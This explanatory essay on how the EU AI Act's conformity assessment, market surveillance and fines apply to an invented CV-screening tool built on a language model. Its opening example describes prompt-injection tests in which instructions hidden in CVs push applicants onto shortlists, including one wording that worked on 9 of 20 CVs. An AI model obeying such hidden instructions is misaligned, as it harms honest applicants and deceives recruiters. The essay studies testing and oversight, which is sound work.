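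> On 8 March 2027, testers checked how version 1.0 of the tool, with version 4 of the language model, handles instructions hidden in CVs. The tool removes text that is invisible on the page and alerts the recruiter. The testers tried 400 different instructions, once each and without feedback. Six CVs (1.5%, upper bound 2.9%) reached a shortlist that the same CVs without the instructions missed. The limit for the upper bound, set on 5 February, was 3%. Two testers with a subscription then spent two days finding a wording that worked for 9 of 20 CVs. The firm has blocked that wording but expects that others exist. If 200 of 10,000 applicants hide instructions, three to six honest applicants a year may lose a shortlist place, and more if a successful wording spreads. The head of product accepted this risk because recruiters read every shortlisted CV. The next entry covers tests on hidden keywords.

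This entry takes up less than half a page but, unlike the thin entry, is specific enough to dispute. An authority might object that busy recruiters don't compare CVs with extracted text, or that 3% is too much when the applicants who bear the risk had no say in it.

### The firm is its own first examiner

The CV-screening tool goes through the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

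Annex VI doesn't require different people to write and examine the documentation. In a firm of 40 people, the engineer who built the filter might also test it, describe it and approve the description.

The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286*, should help somewhat. It defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process", although an organisation may audit itself. It also distinguishes verification from validation, which providers could easily confuse. *Verification* confirms with objective evidence that a product meets a stated requirement, while *validation* also covers whether the requirement is adequate for the product's purpose.

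Testing the tool on the 400 CVs verifies that it stays within the firm's 3% limit, but can't validate the limit itself, because no number of test CVs can show how many honest applicants may fairly lose a place. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft mentions consulting the people affected and review by independent experts. An afternoon with a few recruiters and job seekers would provide better evidence on whether the limit is fair than testing another thousand CVs.

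### When an outside body examines the file

A system that identifies people remotely by their faces falls under the biometrics heading of Annex III, where self-assessment depends on harmonised standards. No harmonised standard for Article 15 is available yet, so a provider would currently need a notified body to assess the system. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to the European Commission's copy of Article 43.

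Annex VII allows the notified body to do much more than read the documentation. It can obtain access to the training and test data, and it can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can also obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters.

A notified body that received the thin entry could therefore ask for the success rate, and run its own attacks if the answer was poor. The buyer of a CV tool does not have this protection. The Commission can change this without a new law, because Article 43 lets it extend all or part of the outside assessment to the other Annex III headings. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

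### What an authority can demand later

A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, may examine the tool after a complaint or on its own initiative. Under Article 21, it can require the firm to provide the documents needed to show conformity, in an official EU language the authority easily understands, and to give it access to any logs under the firm's control.

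The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where it needs them for its work. This can include remote access through a programming interface. For the invented tool, the authority could obtain the 400 test CVs as well as the report about them.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets and probably don't hinder the authority much in this case. It could learn from the code how the filter works and which instructions the firm gives the language model, but not how the model reacts to a new piece of white text.

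Testing the tool would show how it handles CVs that contain hidden instructions. EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. An official could presumably subscribe to the tool as an ordinary employer, invent a vacancy and upload such CVs.

The authority may also be able to learn more about the language model than the firm can. Under Article 75, in the 2024 text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an authority that can't get the information it needs about a general-purpose model may ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the model's developer also sold the CV tool, the AI Office would normally supervise the tool. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to tools sold by another company in the developer's group.

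Rejected applicants have no right to see the documentation. They can complain to the market surveillance authority, or to a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Under the 2026 amendment, the public body requests the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

### The fines

Under Article 99, a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching its main duties, according to the text published by the law firm activeMind.legal. These duties include meeting Article 15 and keeping proper documentation. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. In each case, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower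 for smaller ones.

| Breach | The invented firm (turnover €5 million) | A large company (turnover €2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's duties | Up to €150,000 | Up to €60 million |
| Misleading reply to an authority | Up to €50,000 | Up to €20 million |

These are ceilings, and authorities have to consider matters such as how far the company cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself.

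The lower maximum fine for misleading replies gives firms an incentive to hide security flaws. A firm that knows its tool is insecure risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover if the authority finds out, and at most another 1% for hiding it. Cooperation can reduce the fine for the original breach, which makes honesty somewhat more attractive. The rule on misleading information also applies only to replies, so it doesn't cover an evasive entry that no authority or notified body ever requests.

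The 2026 amendment added a fine that could help small providers. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists the duties in Article 25(2) and (4), including the written agreement between a provider and its suppliers. A model developer that refuses to make such an agreement may therefore risk a fine of its own.

### Are there enough people to check?

Most of the evidence on capacity concerns delays, including delays in setting up national authorities, which helped to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment lets notified bodies that already work under product laws, such as the one on medical devices, assess AI before they have a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. This should prevent a gap in assessment for surgical robots, but it doesn't improve anyone's ability to attack a language model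 to test its security.

Buscemi and colleagues also write that member states are unevenly prepared and that notified bodies are being designated gradually. Authorities that lack expertise can ask for help from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. SpringLex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025) requires them to send the request to the AI Office and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. This process may suit a major investigation better than a routine check of one small firm's file.

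None of this shows how many officials can run a prompt injection test, the number that matters most for this tool. The work is easier to estimate. If the firm answered all 488 questions in the recruitment toolkit and an official spent ten minutes on each answer, reviewing one product's answers would take about 81 hours, or two working weeks. Repeating the prompt injection test with 400 CVs might take a day or two, and the computing would cost €4 at one cent per CV.

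### Paper compliance, or something to hold the firm to?

One objection to this system is that a provider can complete every document without making its product safer. *Lost in Vagueness* predicts superficial compliance where requirements are vague, and the thin entry shows how easy that would be. The firm chooses the test, the limit and the examiner, and perhaps nobody outside the firm reads the result.

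The charge is more serious for security than for some other requirements, because better evidence is available. Buscemi and colleagues divide their checks into *controls*, which cover procedures and safeguards, and *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls, but five of the seven on robustness and security are tests. A provider that documents its security only with policies and procedures therefore leaves out most of what specialists would look for.

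Defenders of the system can reply that signed and dated reports create accountability even if nobody reads them at first. Suppose an authority repeats the test on the same version in 2029 and 60 of the 400 CVs succeed instead of six. The firm then has to explain a specific claim, and it can't say it never considered hidden text. Having to sign also gives an engineer a reason to refuse to approve a false result, although Article 99 directs the fine at the firm rather than the engineer.

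This reply is convincing for the detailed entry but not for the thin one. Someone who signs a statement that a tool "met the company's security requirements" has promised almost nothing, and a later failure wouldn't prove the statement false.

Accountability also depends on how likely someone is to check the file. If an authority examined one such firm in a hundred each year and always imposed the maximum fine of €150,000, the expected fine for a bad file would be €1,500 a year. Hiring two testers for two days at €500 a day each would cost €2,000, so a firm that cared only about fines might skip the test. Employers could give it another reason to test by asking for the success rate before buying. A large employer has good reason to ask, since the system's failures would affect its own shortlists.

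On balance, the rules do allow compliance that exists only on paper, but a good file can support more than that. Authorities could strongly influence which becomes normal. If they bought a few CV tools each year under a cover identity, repeated the providers' own tests and published any differences in the results, providers would take a greater risk by writing vague entries. An obvious place to start would be a firm whose file contains no repeatable test.
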